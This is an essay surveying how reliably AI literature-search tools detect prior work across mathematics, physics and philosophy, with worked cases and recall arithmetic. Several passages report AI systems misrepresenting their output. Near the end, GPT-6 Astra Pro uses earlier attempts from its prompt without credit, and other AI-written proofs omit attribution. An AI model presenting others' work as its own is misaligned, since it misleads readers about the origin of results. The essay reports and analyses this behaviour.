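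Physicists disagree about how much the old result covers. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, regards Hsu's question as a valid unsolved problem, because a recent nonlinear model by Kaplan and Rajendran has not yet been shown to violate causality. Hsu replied similarly to Oppenheim's post, saying that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model avoids the old argument, but Oppenheim thinks the argument still applies. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, objects to Hsu's paper for a different reason. He accepts that nonlinear theories lose causality, but argues that the equation Hsu analysed is consistent with relativity in the sense Hsu denies.

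A search tool would therefore have trouble labelling this match, because the papers from 1990 and 1991 clearly bear on Hsu's question, but whether they already answer it depends on a technical dispute about one model. Oppenheim asked several AI models to review Hsu's paper. Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough until he told it about the earlier work, while GPT-5.1 pointed out unprompted that the paper made no new contribution. Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all identified the problem with the criterion only after he prompted them.

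## How does philosophy compare, and why might it be harder?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of AI literature search in philosophy, comparable to the 111 theorem queries or the eight physics projects, so we don't know how often a tool finds an earlier version of a philosophical argument. The evidence comes from broad tests that include the humanities, trials by individual philosophers, and studies of related abilities. Philosophy is probably harder for the tools, but this conclusion is based more on what a match requires than on measurements.

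### Tests that include the humanities

The closest comparison between fields is *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). It used a language model to turn survey articles from 75 fields into questions, each with a list of up to eight things a good answer should contain, such as a finding, a comparison or a reference to a key paper. It measured how much of each list 18 AI systems covered in their answers. On average, answers in the physical sciences scored 4.8 points higher than answers in the humanities.

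This gap is small, and the true gap for philosophy could be quite different. Only 362 of the 21,400 questions come from the humanities, and none of the 31 experts who checked the material worked in philosophy. The team also removed questions where experts would likely accept very different answers. That makes marking easier but probably removes many of the questions philosophers argue about.

The scores also measure how complete an answer is, not whether the system found a particular earlier work. Overall, the systems were weak at naming the right papers. The best system, Perplexity's deep research agent, fully covered fewer than 11% of the list items that called for a specific paper.

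Other large tests provide even less evidence about philosophy. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers, including some in the humanities and social sciences, on which of two models answered a question better. Both models received the same passages from a separate search system, so the votes compare how well the models write, not how well they search. The votes also can't show whether answers are worse in one field than another. *ScholarGym* (2026) does test search, but its 570,000 papers are from computer science, physics and mathematics.

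### PhilLit, a search tool for philosophers

In February 2026, the philosophy blog Daily Nous published a guest post by the philosophers Himmelreich and Meyer, *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* They had built PhilLit, a free, open-source tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Given a topic or question, it produces an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography. Himmelreich and Meyer intend the overview as a starting point for reading, not as text to publish.

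PhilLit searches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PhilPapers (the main index of philosophical work), Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (book reviews), Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, arXiv and CrossRef. An online copy of its instructions, *Philosophy Research Skill*, tells Claude to start with encyclopedia articles and look up the foundational works in their bibliographies, then search PhilPapers and the general databases and follow citations in both directions. Starting with encyclopedias suits an overview better than a novelty check, because an argument that everyone has overlooked is unlikely to be in an encyclopedia.

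A review cost an average of $9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $13 with Opus 4.6. Stronger models have come out since.

PhilLit checks every title, author, journal, volume, page range and year against database records, and deletes any detail it can't confirm. The bibliography may therefore have gaps, but Himmelreich and Meyer say it won't contain fabrications. The design should prevent most fabrications, though nobody seems to have published a count.

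Checking a reference's details does not show whether the overview interprets the work correctly. A database can confirm that Harry Frankfurt published "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" in 1971. The reference would pass every such check even if the overview wrongly said that Frankfurt defines free will as the freedom to do what one wants. Frankfurt calls that freedom of action, and says that free will is the freedom to have the will one wants.

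The material PhilLit collects adds to this risk. The instructions are largely about finding abstracts. If an important book has none, Claude uses the opening paragraphs of a review, which, the instructions warn, may include the reviewer's own evaluation. A summary of the book could then repeat the reviewer's reading of it while citing the book correctly.

Himmelreich and Meyer want a review to be accurate, comprehensive, perceptive and helpful, but they write that "we don't know" how close PhilLit comes to this. They announced two validation studies, in which philosophers would run the tool on topics they know well or comment on reviews that others had generated. No results from either study seem to have been published by early December 2026.

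### Philosophers' own trials

Richard Chappell, a moral philosopher, tried PhilLit soon after the announcement. A set-up problem left his first run without one of its search services, and the run cost him more than $20. He called the tool promising and commented on the set-up and the price, but he didn't say whether the overview was accurate.

Another commenter, Dan Dennis, sometimes uses ChatGPT to find reading in unfamiliar areas. He found that it misses a lot because it can't open books or paywalled journals. It even misses some free abstracts because it doesn't click the button that displays them.

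Justin Weinberg, who runs Daily Nous, had a similar problem with a tool for synthesising scientific literature that he had seen discussed in Nature. It didn't seem to have access to much philosophy, so it was no use to him. He didn't name the tool, but it was probably OpenScholar, which the research institute Ai2 had just announced in *Now in Nature* (2026). OpenScholar was built to search open-access papers, so it may have failed more because of its collection than because of its model.

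Other trials tested how well a model explains philosophy it learned in training. Jason Bridges asked GPT-5 for an essay arguing that T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, neglects people as particular individuals. Leiter Reports' *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* printed the result and called it "alarmingly competent". The essay begins by correctly describing the theory as the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles no one could reasonably reject.

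Later, though, the essay describes Scanlon as requiring principles to be "acceptable to all rational agents", which is a different condition. A generous person might accept a principle that demands a huge sacrifice from them, even though they could reasonably reject it. And someone in a strong bargaining position might refuse terms rationally but unreasonably. A reader who didn't know Scanlon's work could easily miss the change.

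In a comment on Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*, Eric Steinhart says he used the free version of GPT-5 to find out which parts of the physicist Xiao-Gang Wen's research programme were established and which were speculative. He checked the summary against Wen's papers and found no sign of hallucination. This was a sensible check, but the subject was physics, and Steinhart says he doesn't know enough physics to tell by himself where Wen begins to speculate.

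Earlier opinions were less favourable. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who did not find the models of the time useful. They judged the models as thinking partners and complained that the models lacked stable beliefs and curiosity, so the interviews reveal little about search.

### Is reading the literature part of the work?

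Much of the discussion under the PhilLit post was about whether philosophers should want such a tool. Alexei Kazakov argued that a novelist wouldn't want an AI tool to read fiction for them, and that reading philosophy should be one of the joys of the job. He thinks that if it feels like drudgery, philosophers should change how the profession works instead of handing the reading to a computer.

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, replied with different comparisons. Someone who wanted to cure cancer would welcome a summary of promising research, and someone studying dark matter would welcome a good reading list. He thinks the disagreement is about the purpose of philosophical research. If philosophers do it to become better people, they shouldn't use AI for it, but if they do it to increase collective understanding, they should judge the tools by their results.

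An anonymous junior professor called this a false dichotomy, because increasing collective understanding depends on philosophers developing intellectual virtues. This seems right, but how much it counts against a tool depends on what the tool replaces. Kazakov's objection is strong against a summary that someone reads instead of the papers, but much weaker against a list of papers to read. Himmelreich says he likes reading but spends too much time searching, and still discovers months later that he has missed crucial publications.

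Philosophers also have a practical reason to keep reading. Recognising an earlier version of an argument takes someone who knows the debate well, so philosophers who rely on summaries may become worse at checking them. Even on Wallace's view, there are no results yet that would justify using the tools for novelty checks.

### What models assume about philosophers' views

If a tool can't open an article, it may guess the argument from the title and the author's specialism. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, provide indirect evidence of how such guesses go wrong. They collected profiles of 277 philosophers who had answered questions from the PhilPapers survey, which covers 100 philosophical issues. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, details such as each philosopher's specialisms and doctoral training, and asked the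 models to answer as that person would.

The models made philosophers too similar. The real answers to a question had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the simulated ones. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated. Across the models, errors were smallest on whether other minds exist, where philosophers nearly all agree, and largest on immortality.

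The models also exaggerated what specialists have in common. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the simulated answers, the difference averaged 69 points.

Some of this would happen even if a model knew the profession perfectly, because Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most likely answer each time. If 60% of the specialists in a field hold some view and 40% of other philosophers do, the best single guess is "yes" for every specialist and "no" for everyone else, which turns a 20-point difference into a 100-point one. So the study is better evidence about what happens when a model guesses than about what it knows.

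A few results are harder to explain this way. Three models portrayed specialists in the philosophy of biology as, on average, 66 points less likely than others to hold a psychological view of personal identity. The real specialists in the sample were 4 points more likely to hold it, but there were fewer than five of them, so this comparison is weak.

None of the models read anything the philosophers had written, so the study doesn't measure how well models summarise a paper. It does suggest that guessing an author's views from their specialism would miss unusual ones. That matters for a novelty check, because the earlier paper a researcher needs may be the one in which a specialist disagreed with the rest of the field.

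### A theorem, a physical model and an argument

Three examples show how the work of recognising a match differs between the fields. The searches are imaginary, but the earlier works are real.

Suppose a mathematician proves that any network of n points with more than n²/4 links contains three points that are all linked to each other. In 1941, Pál Turán proved that if a network has no group of r + 1 points that are all linked to each other, it has at most

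(1 − 1/r) × n²/2

links. Setting r = 2 gives n²/4, so Turán's theorem includes the new one. To confirm the match, a reader has to check that both authors mean the same kind of network, with at most one link between any two points and none from a point to itself, and then substitute one number. Two careful readers would reach the same conclusion.

Now suppose a cosmologist proposes that a new field φ drove inflation and that the field has the energy density

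V(φ) = A(1 − e^(−√(2/3) φ))²

where A is a constant and φ is in Planck units. A well-known model that goes back to Alexei Starobinsky's work in 1980 has no separate field of this kind. Instead, it adds a term proportional to R² to the equations of gravity, where R measures the curvature of spacetime. But a change of variables turns the extra term into a field with exactly this energy density, so both models describe the same inflation.

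The two models may still differ in what happens after inflation. In the older model, the change of variables also determines how the field interacts with ordinary particles. The cosmologist could choose a different interaction, which would change how the universe filled with hot matter. A physicist therefore has to decide which predictions the claim is about before calling the older model a match. A calculation can then settle whether the two models agree on those predictions.

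The philosophical example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier described people who have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and who therefore don't seem to know it. Suppose he had asked a search tool whether anyone had made this argument before.

The best candidate for a precursor to Gettier's counterexamples would be a passage in Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948). Russell imagines someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, and so has a true belief about the time but not knowledge. Looking at a clock is normally a good reason for such a belief, so the case could have served Gettier's purpose. But Russell used it to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge, and he didn't direct it against the view Gettier attacked, that justified true belief is knowledge.

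One philosopher might say that Russell already had the counterexample and Gettier only pointed out what it refutes. Another might say that pointing this out was the whole argument, so Gettier's paper was new. They could agree about what Russell wrote and still disagree about whether it matches Gettier's claim, and no substitution or calculation would settle the disagreement.

### Books and paywalled text

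The simplest explanation for a gap between the fields is that the tools lack access to enough philosophical text. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), PhilPapers indexes more than 2.5 million works, but copyright usually keeps their full texts out of training data. Mathematicians and physicists post much of their work on arXiv, so TheoremSearch could index millions of individual statements. Russell's clock takes up a few lines of a long book, so a tool limited to titles and abstracts couldn't find it.

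The explanation fits what Weinberg and Dennis reported, but models don't seem to know philosophy worse in every respect. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 papers from memory. The suggested works existed more often for papers in the humanities and social sciences than for those in the exact sciences. One reason may be that the humanities and social sciences cite older works, which the model is more likely to know.

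In every field, the real works GPT-4o suggested tended to have more citations than those the papers' authors had cited. Over 60% of the real works it suggested were among the most cited 1% for their field and year. This bias toward highly cited work therefore doesn't set philosophy apart.

The figures for philosophy are very uncertain, because only 15 of the 10,000 papers were in philosophy. Algaba and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, using only the most cited works from each paper's own reference list. In that comparison, the difference was no longer statistically significant for philosophy, history, geography, geology or medicine. For philosophy, this could be due to the small sample.

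Missing text is therefore a likely cause of missed matches, and it would be the easiest to fix. A library could give a tool access to its books and journals, and PhilLit could add free archives such as PhilSci-Archive, as one commenter suggested.

### Words that change meaning

Philosophers use "internalism" for a view about justification in epistemology, one about moral motivation in ethics, and one about the content of thoughts in the philosophy of mind. A search tool can often distinguish these by the surrounding words. Distinguishing meanings is harder when authors in the same debate use a word differently, or when a small change of wording changes the theory, as with "reasonable" and "rational" in the essay on Scanlon.

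Mathematics has this problem too, as Aletheia's misreadings of Erdős problems show. But mathematicians usually define their terms, so a search engine such as Matlas can copy the definitions into each statement. This helps less in philosophy, where philosophers often disagree about the definitions themselves. Gettier and his opponents, for example, all used the word "knowledge" but disagreed about what counts as knowledge.

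*The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (Noichl, 2024) describes a pilot project that comes fairly close to a theorem index for philosophy. GPT-4o extracted the positions discussed in 1,025 articles on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. For each position, it recorded a definition from the text, a score from −1 (the author is against it) to 1 (the author is in favour), and the passage supporting that score. The result was a list of 6,059 positions.

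Noichl gave GPT-4o candidate names from an earlier pass to keep the labels consistent. He considers the extraction reliable, and his map of the field put supporters and opponents of well-known arguments in sensible places. But he gives no accuracy figure, so it's unclear how often one label covers two different views or two labels cover the same view.

### No agreed standard for "the same claim"

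Turán's theorem either implies the new result or doesn't, but philosophers have no similar rule for deciding whether Russell anticipated Gettier. They could require the same conclusion, premises, example or target, and the answer would depend on which they chose.

Philosophy differs less from physics, as the dispute over Hsu's paper shows. But much of that dispute is about whether one model allows faster-than-light signals, which a calculation could in principle settle. The disagreement about Russell could continue even if neither side had made a mistake.

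Disagreement about what counts as a match makes a tool's accuracy harder to measure. If two philosophers agree on only 75% of proposed matches, a tool that always agrees with the first will score 75% when the second marks its answers. A low score in philosophy could then come partly from the marking. In the *ResearchQA* test, experts agreed 84% of the time on which of two answers was better, but none of them were philosophers and they weren't judging matches. No one seems to have measured how often philosophers agree on whether an argument is new.

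### No quick check on a proposed match

A mathematician who is referred to Turán's theorem can confirm the match in minutes. Checking a reference to *Human Knowledge* takes longer, because a philosopher has to find the passage and read enough around it to see what Russell was trying to show. For a theory like Scanlon's, which depends on terms he develops over a whole book, this could take days.

Slow checking makes a search less useful even when the tool finds the right work. If each candidate takes an hour to check, a list of twenty takes half a week, and the philosopher may give up before reaching the right one. Slow checking also makes it time-consuming to test these tools, which may be partly why philosophy has no such test.

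### The experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair comparison would give the same tool the same kind of task in mathematics, theoretical physics and philosophy. The testers would collect recent claims in each field for which specialists already know of an earlier match. They could find these in withdrawal notices, corrections and referee reports. They would have to leave out any match already discussed online, such as the one between Gettier and Russell, because the tool could look up the answer.

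A specialist would then restate each claim in their own words, without seeing the earlier work. The tool would get the same time and budget for every claim. The testers would also include claims with no known match, to see how often the tool presents an unrelated paper as a match. Specialists would judge every proposed match without knowing whether it came from a person or a tool.

Some variations would help to separate the possible causes of a gap:

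| Possible cause | What the testers would add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing text | Give the tool the full text of every earlier work | Philosophy catches up with the other fields |
| Changing terms | Restate each claim in the earlier author's vocabulary | Philosophy catches up with the other fields |
| No agreed standard | Have two specialists judge every candidate separately | Philosophers agree with each other less often |
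| No quick check | Time every judgement | Philosophers take longer per candidate |

The test would need to be fairly large. If the tool succeeds about half the time and there are n claims in each field, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two fields is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5/n)

A test with 100 claims per field could detect a large gap, of about 14 points or more. Detecting a gap of 5 points, about the size of the one in *ResearchQA*, would take around 800 claims per field.

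A meteorology study is a partial model for such a test. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools with a published review of 102 articles on one weather pattern, and tested finding, interpreting and synthesising the articles as separate steps. A philosophical version could also start from an expert's review. PhilLit's planned studies would show what philosophers think of its reviews, but they don't include other fields. Nobody seems to have compared all three in one experiment.

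## If a tool finds no earlier work, is the claim new?

If a search finds no earlier work, the claim is more likely to be new, but often only slightly. How much more likely depends on how often claims of that kind are already in the literature, and on how often the tool finds earlier work when it exists.

Suppose researchers submit 1,000 claims, and 300 of them are already in the literature. A tool with 60% recall finds earlier work for 180 of those and misses the other 120. It also finds nothing for the 700 new claims. In total, it finds nothing for 820 claims, and 120 of those (about 15%) are already published.

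Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer for any pair of numbers. If p is the share of such claims that are already known and r is the tool's recall, then

P(known, given a null search) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.6, this is 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. If recall is only 20%, it is 0.24/0.94, or about 26%, which is barely better than the 30% before the search. Here are the results for some other values:

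| Share already known before the search | After a null search, recall 20% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 38% | 13% |

Recall of 60% is generous for the tools researchers have tested so far. In early 2026, TheoremSearch returned the right theorem among its first 20 results for 45% of queries, and in autumn 2025, GPT-5 found at most 56% of the published solutions to "open" Erdős problems. At 45% recall, the 15% becomes 19%.

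The starting share p is harder to estimate, because it depends on where the claim came from. Feng and colleagues say that people's results very rarely turn out to be redundant in the way that AI solutions to Erdős problems have, so p could be far below 30% for a specialist's own theorem. It is probably higher for results that a model produces easily. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at these problems, in which only 1–2% of attempts succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Easier problems are also more likely to have a forgotten solution.

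On Tao's wiki, people later found comparable literature for about 30% of the results that AI had produced more or less alone. Most of these problems had already been through at least one unsuccessful search, so the figure is closer to what the formula gives after a null search than to an estimate of p.

### What the formula assumes

The value used for recall, r, has to suit the claim being checked. Testers can measure recall only with earlier work they already know about, which excludes the most obscure papers. Recall for overlooked work is therefore probably lower than the published scores.

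In the formula, a match also counts as found only if somebody recognises it. If the right paper is in the results 60% of the time and the researcher sees its relevance in 85% of those cases, the effective recall is 51%, and 17% of the claims with no match found are old.

The formula also assumes that the tool never reports a match for a new claim. If it reports a match for a share f of new claims, the last part of the formula, 1 − p, becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). The formula treats every claim as either known or new, although earlier work often covers only part of a claim.

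Searching again helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. If two tools each have 60% recall and their misses are independent, a second search that finds nothing lowers the chance that earlier work exists from 15% to about 6%. But if every tool finds the 60% of earlier works that are online and misses the rest, each tool still has 60% recall, and the chance stays at 15% however many more searches find nothing.

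### Erdős problem 281

Something like this happened with problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. It starts with an infinite list of whole numbers n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …. For each nᵢ, one chooses a remainder aᵢ and crosses out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by nᵢ. Suppose that, whatever the remainders, the integers left at the end have density 0, meaning they make up a vanishing share of all integers. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there is then a k such that using only the first k numbers leaves a density below ε, whatever the remainders.

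In January 2026, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to obtain a proof that the answer to a mathematical question was yes. The announcement said there were no prior solutions. The Decoder reported that Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Tao also listed it on his wiki among the results with no comparable literature.

The forum member KoishiChan soon found a short route to the answer through two old results. The first is Rogers' theorem, which implies that for a finite list, the density left over is greatest when every remainder is 0, that is, when all the multiples are crossed out. With the list 2, 4, for example, crossing out multiples leaves the odd numbers, a density of 1/2. Choosing remainder 0 for 2 and remainder 1 for 4 leaves only 1/4.

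So it's enough to consider multiples. For these, a 1936 theorem by Harold Davenport and Erdős himself implies that if the whole list leaves density 0, the density left by the first k numbers shrinks to 0 as k grows. (This isn't obvious, because a shrinking sequence of sets can keep a density above 1/2 at every step and still end up empty.) Some k therefore brings the density below ε for multiples, and by Rogers' theorem the same k works for every other choice of remainders.

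Tao moved the problem to the part of his wiki for results with comparable literature. He explained that Rogers' theorem has appeared in print only on three pages of a 1966 book by Halberstam and Roth, who credit it in a footnote to an unpublished communication from Rogers. Tao knew of only three papers that cite or mention it. He couldn't find it online, which he thought might be why AI tools didn't know about it. Human experts had missed it too. A well-known 2007 paper on a related Erdős problem mentions the theorem only because a colleague, Tenenbaum, told its five authors about it.

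Any tool limited to online text probably had almost no chance of finding the earlier work behind this claim, so searches that found nothing were almost no evidence that the result was new. Even a tool with access to the book would have had to combine Rogers' theorem with the 1936 paper, because neither source alone answers problem 281.

The label changed so quickly that Feng and colleagues, writing later that month, list problem 281 in a table of problems that AI had solved autonomously but say in the text that the solution had proved redundant. Tao still considers GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different" from the one in the literature. The proof may therefore be new even though the theorem is not, and a researcher would need to search for each separately.

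A search can also be correct in finding no earlier solution to a problem but still miss earlier work whose methods solve it, as with problem 728. Tao considers the AI-generated solution the first to address that problem explicitly, but notes that Pomerance has since shown that the methods in one of Pomerance's earlier papers also solve it.

A tool that looks only for papers citing a problem will miss any answer published before the problem was posed. Feng and colleagues mention Erdős's problem 707, which an offhand example in a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall disproves. Erdős posed the problem decades later, so Hall's paper couldn't have cited it.

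### A random sample of conjectures

Erdős problems are old and famous, so they may not be typical. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026. It used two models to remove any that weren't really open. GPT-5 Mini labelled each conjecture after reading it with the 20 lines before and after. GPT-5.4 then checked 2,261 of those that passed and removed another 337.

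The team drew 200 of the remaining 1,924 at random, each from a different paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove or disprove them, with web search available. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the ones that were still unresolved, without web search. The models produced 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, of which 84% passed a review by another instance of the same model. No experts checked them, so these aren't counts of solved problems.

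Nine of the proofs were for conjectures already settled in a revised version of the source paper or in a later preprint by other people. For three of the nine, the model also gave its own argument. Jenne and colleagues found other conjectures that follow almost immediately from existing results.

Nine out of 200 is 4.5%, but the true share is probably higher, because the team looked for later preprints only among the conjectures that a model claimed to have proved. The 4.5% also doesn't measure how often AI literature search fails, because GPT-5 Mini judged whether a conjecture was open mainly from the surrounding text, which can't mention a preprint that came out later. When GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web, it found later solutions for some of these conjectures.

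A search that finds no earlier work is current only as of the day it was run, and for a conjecture in an active field it may be out of date within months. Someone who searched in March and announces a result in September needs to search again.

The sample also included many answers that may be unpublished because they're too simple. Another instance of the same model rated about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a ring of five points, each linked to its two neighbours. Jenne and colleagues suspect that some of these simple counterexamples work only because the conjecture's authors left out a condition when stating it.

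Even if a search correctly found no earlier publication of such a counterexample, this wouldn't show that the counterexample was a discovery, because people may have known it without writing it down. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about the AI solutions to Erdős problems that have no known precursor. They consider it "highly plausible" that people found these solutions years ago and never published them because they didn't seem important enough.

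### Can a model judge whether an idea is new?

Even when a tool has the right papers, it still has to decide whether they cover the claim. Liu and colleagues tested this decision in isolation, using the novelty checks in "AI scientist" systems, which generate research ideas and discard the ones that seem to exist already.

The test used 95 AI papers from 2026, most likely too recent for the judging model to have seen in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as four research proposals. The mildest rewrite changed only the voice, while the most extreme started from a different theory and replaced exact numbers with general statements. Each check received a proposal and up to 20 papers. In one run, these included the source paper, so the correct answer was to reject the proposal. In the other, the source paper was missing, so the correct answer was to accept it.

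The researchers also used 400 generated ideas that weren't in the earlier literature but that later papers went on to develop, at least in part. A good check should accept these too. The results include ClaimNov, the team's own check, and a filter that Si and colleagues had designed for generated ideas:

| Check | Copies rejected with source present (of 380) | Copies rejected with source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
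|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy, but it also rejected 96% of the new ideas. If 30% of ideas are old, the chance that a rejected idea is old is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.96), or 31%, so a rejection adds almost no information. ScholarEval accepted everything, so its approval adds none. Liu and colleagues had to choose the cut-off for ScholarEval, ResearchAgent and AI-Scientist-v2 themselves, and a different one could improve those tools' scores.

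ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did very well, and the difference between them is within the statistical uncertainty. If 30% of ideas are old (p = 0.3), only about 1.5% of those that ClaimNov accepted as new would be old, provided the source is among the papers it receives. If a search finds the source only 60% of the time, the figure rises to about 15%. A perfect judge would do no better, because it can't match an idea to a paper that the search missed.

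For a much harder part of the test, Liu and colleagues collected 160 cases in which a reviewer for the ICLR conference had said that an earlier paper already established one of a submission's contributions. They gave each check a proposal based on the submission, along with about 20 papers, including the one the reviewer had named. ClaimNov ranked that paper first in only 21% of cases. Simply comparing an embedding of the whole proposal with one of each paper ranked it first in 37%.

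The reviewers' judgments are the closest the study has to a human baseline, but they may have been wrong in some cases. Apart from that, people checked only samples of the labels, so the study doesn't show how well an expert would do on the disguised papers. The same model wrote and judged the proposals, which may have affected the scores.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared models with people, using research questions instead of whole proposals. They had language models reconstruct the questions that 746 computer science papers addressed. They then gave six models the earlier papers behind each question and asked for five new questions.

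For 50 of these cases, two experts and two models compared the original authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five. They judged which was less obvious, and the experts didn't know which question came from where:

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
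| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Overall, the models and the experts had opposite preferences. The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too close to the background papers, even though they were phrased as gaps in the literature.

The experts are not a very reliable standard, though. They agreed with each other in 60% of cases, compared with about 49% expected if they had the same overall preferences but judged at random. The study shows that experts as a group and models leaned in opposite directions, but it's much less clear who was right about any single question.

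The models' answers also depended on how they were asked. When Gemini scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question beat the authors' on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases. When Gemini was given all the questions at once, this rose to 79.3%. But when asked whether a question stayed too close to one background paper, Gemini rated the authors' questions as broader than every model's, which matched the experts' view. Asking a narrow question like this seems to get a more useful answer than asking whether something is new.

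Neither study involved an open search of the literature, and both covered only computer science. The errors also go in both directions, so a reader can't correct for them just by trusting "new" less or "old" more. Sinhahajari and colleagues found models too generous about novelty, whereas most of the checks Liu and colleagues tested rejected many new ideas. Zyskind also found that models made open questions sound almost answered.

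### AI proofs that leave out earlier work

A theorem can be new even if its proof uses someone else's idea. The author still has to credit that idea, and AI-written proofs have repeatedly omitted such credit.

The best-known dispute is about the ten results by Astra that OpenAI released in August 2026. OpenAI at first said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

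One of these improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as the company's own. Miller accuses OpenAI of ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and thinks this amounts to research misconduct.

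The other result is about groups, which are sets of objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra showed that at least one is not. The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

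Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly in this paper, but that the press release ignored them. In his view, the two earlier papers show that people had been making progress on the problem.

OpenAI corrected the wording of its press release and planned small updates to the paper that week. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". This is a reasonable reply about errors in the proofs, but it doesn't explain why Miller's argument appeared without credit.

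The problem also appeared in the second round of First Proof, the challenge with unpublished research problems. Experts graded the answers that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three other systems gave to ten questions. Jenne and colleagues report that at least seven questions received a passing answer. But several solutions had such serious gaps in attribution that the organisers would have considered them plagiarism from a human author.

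In November, the five outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists also said it didn't properly credit the earlier human work behind it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician makes the same complaint about another of the company's proofs. She says it would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew of the earlier results not to credit them.

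### Why the credit goes missing

Her condition that the person knew of the results is important, because the same gap in a reference list can have quite different causes.

The search may have missed an earlier source, which is the most likely explanation when the source is as hard to find as Rogers' theorem. The author could have searched carefully and still missed it, so failing to cite it is an honest mistake that they can correct once somebody points it out.

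The model may instead have learned the idea in training and reproduced it without identifying its source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". GPT-5's proof about error-correcting codes, which matched one in an earlier paper by Alon, looks like an example.

It is difficult to prove that a claim is new. Aletheia solved three Erdős problems that already had solutions in the literature, and the team read the logs of its reasoning to check whether it had copied them directly. They found no sign of copying, but they couldn't rule out that the solutions had reached the model through its training data or other sources. It may also have found the arguments independently, which is plausible for simple ones. A program that checks proofs can't distinguish these cases, because it only tests whether a proof is valid.

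Finally, somebody may have known about the source but credited it poorly. OpenAI's publicity for the non-sofic group seems to be an example, if Fournier-Facio is right that the paper itself made a serious attempt to give credit. A press release can leave out earlier work that the paper cites.

Models can also use earlier work without acknowledging it. In the study of random conjectures, GPT-6 Astra Pro received the two earlier models' attempts along with each unresolved problem. It produced 11 proofs, seven of which built on those attempts without crediting them. The attempts were in the prompt, so neither a failed search nor forgotten training data can explain the omission.

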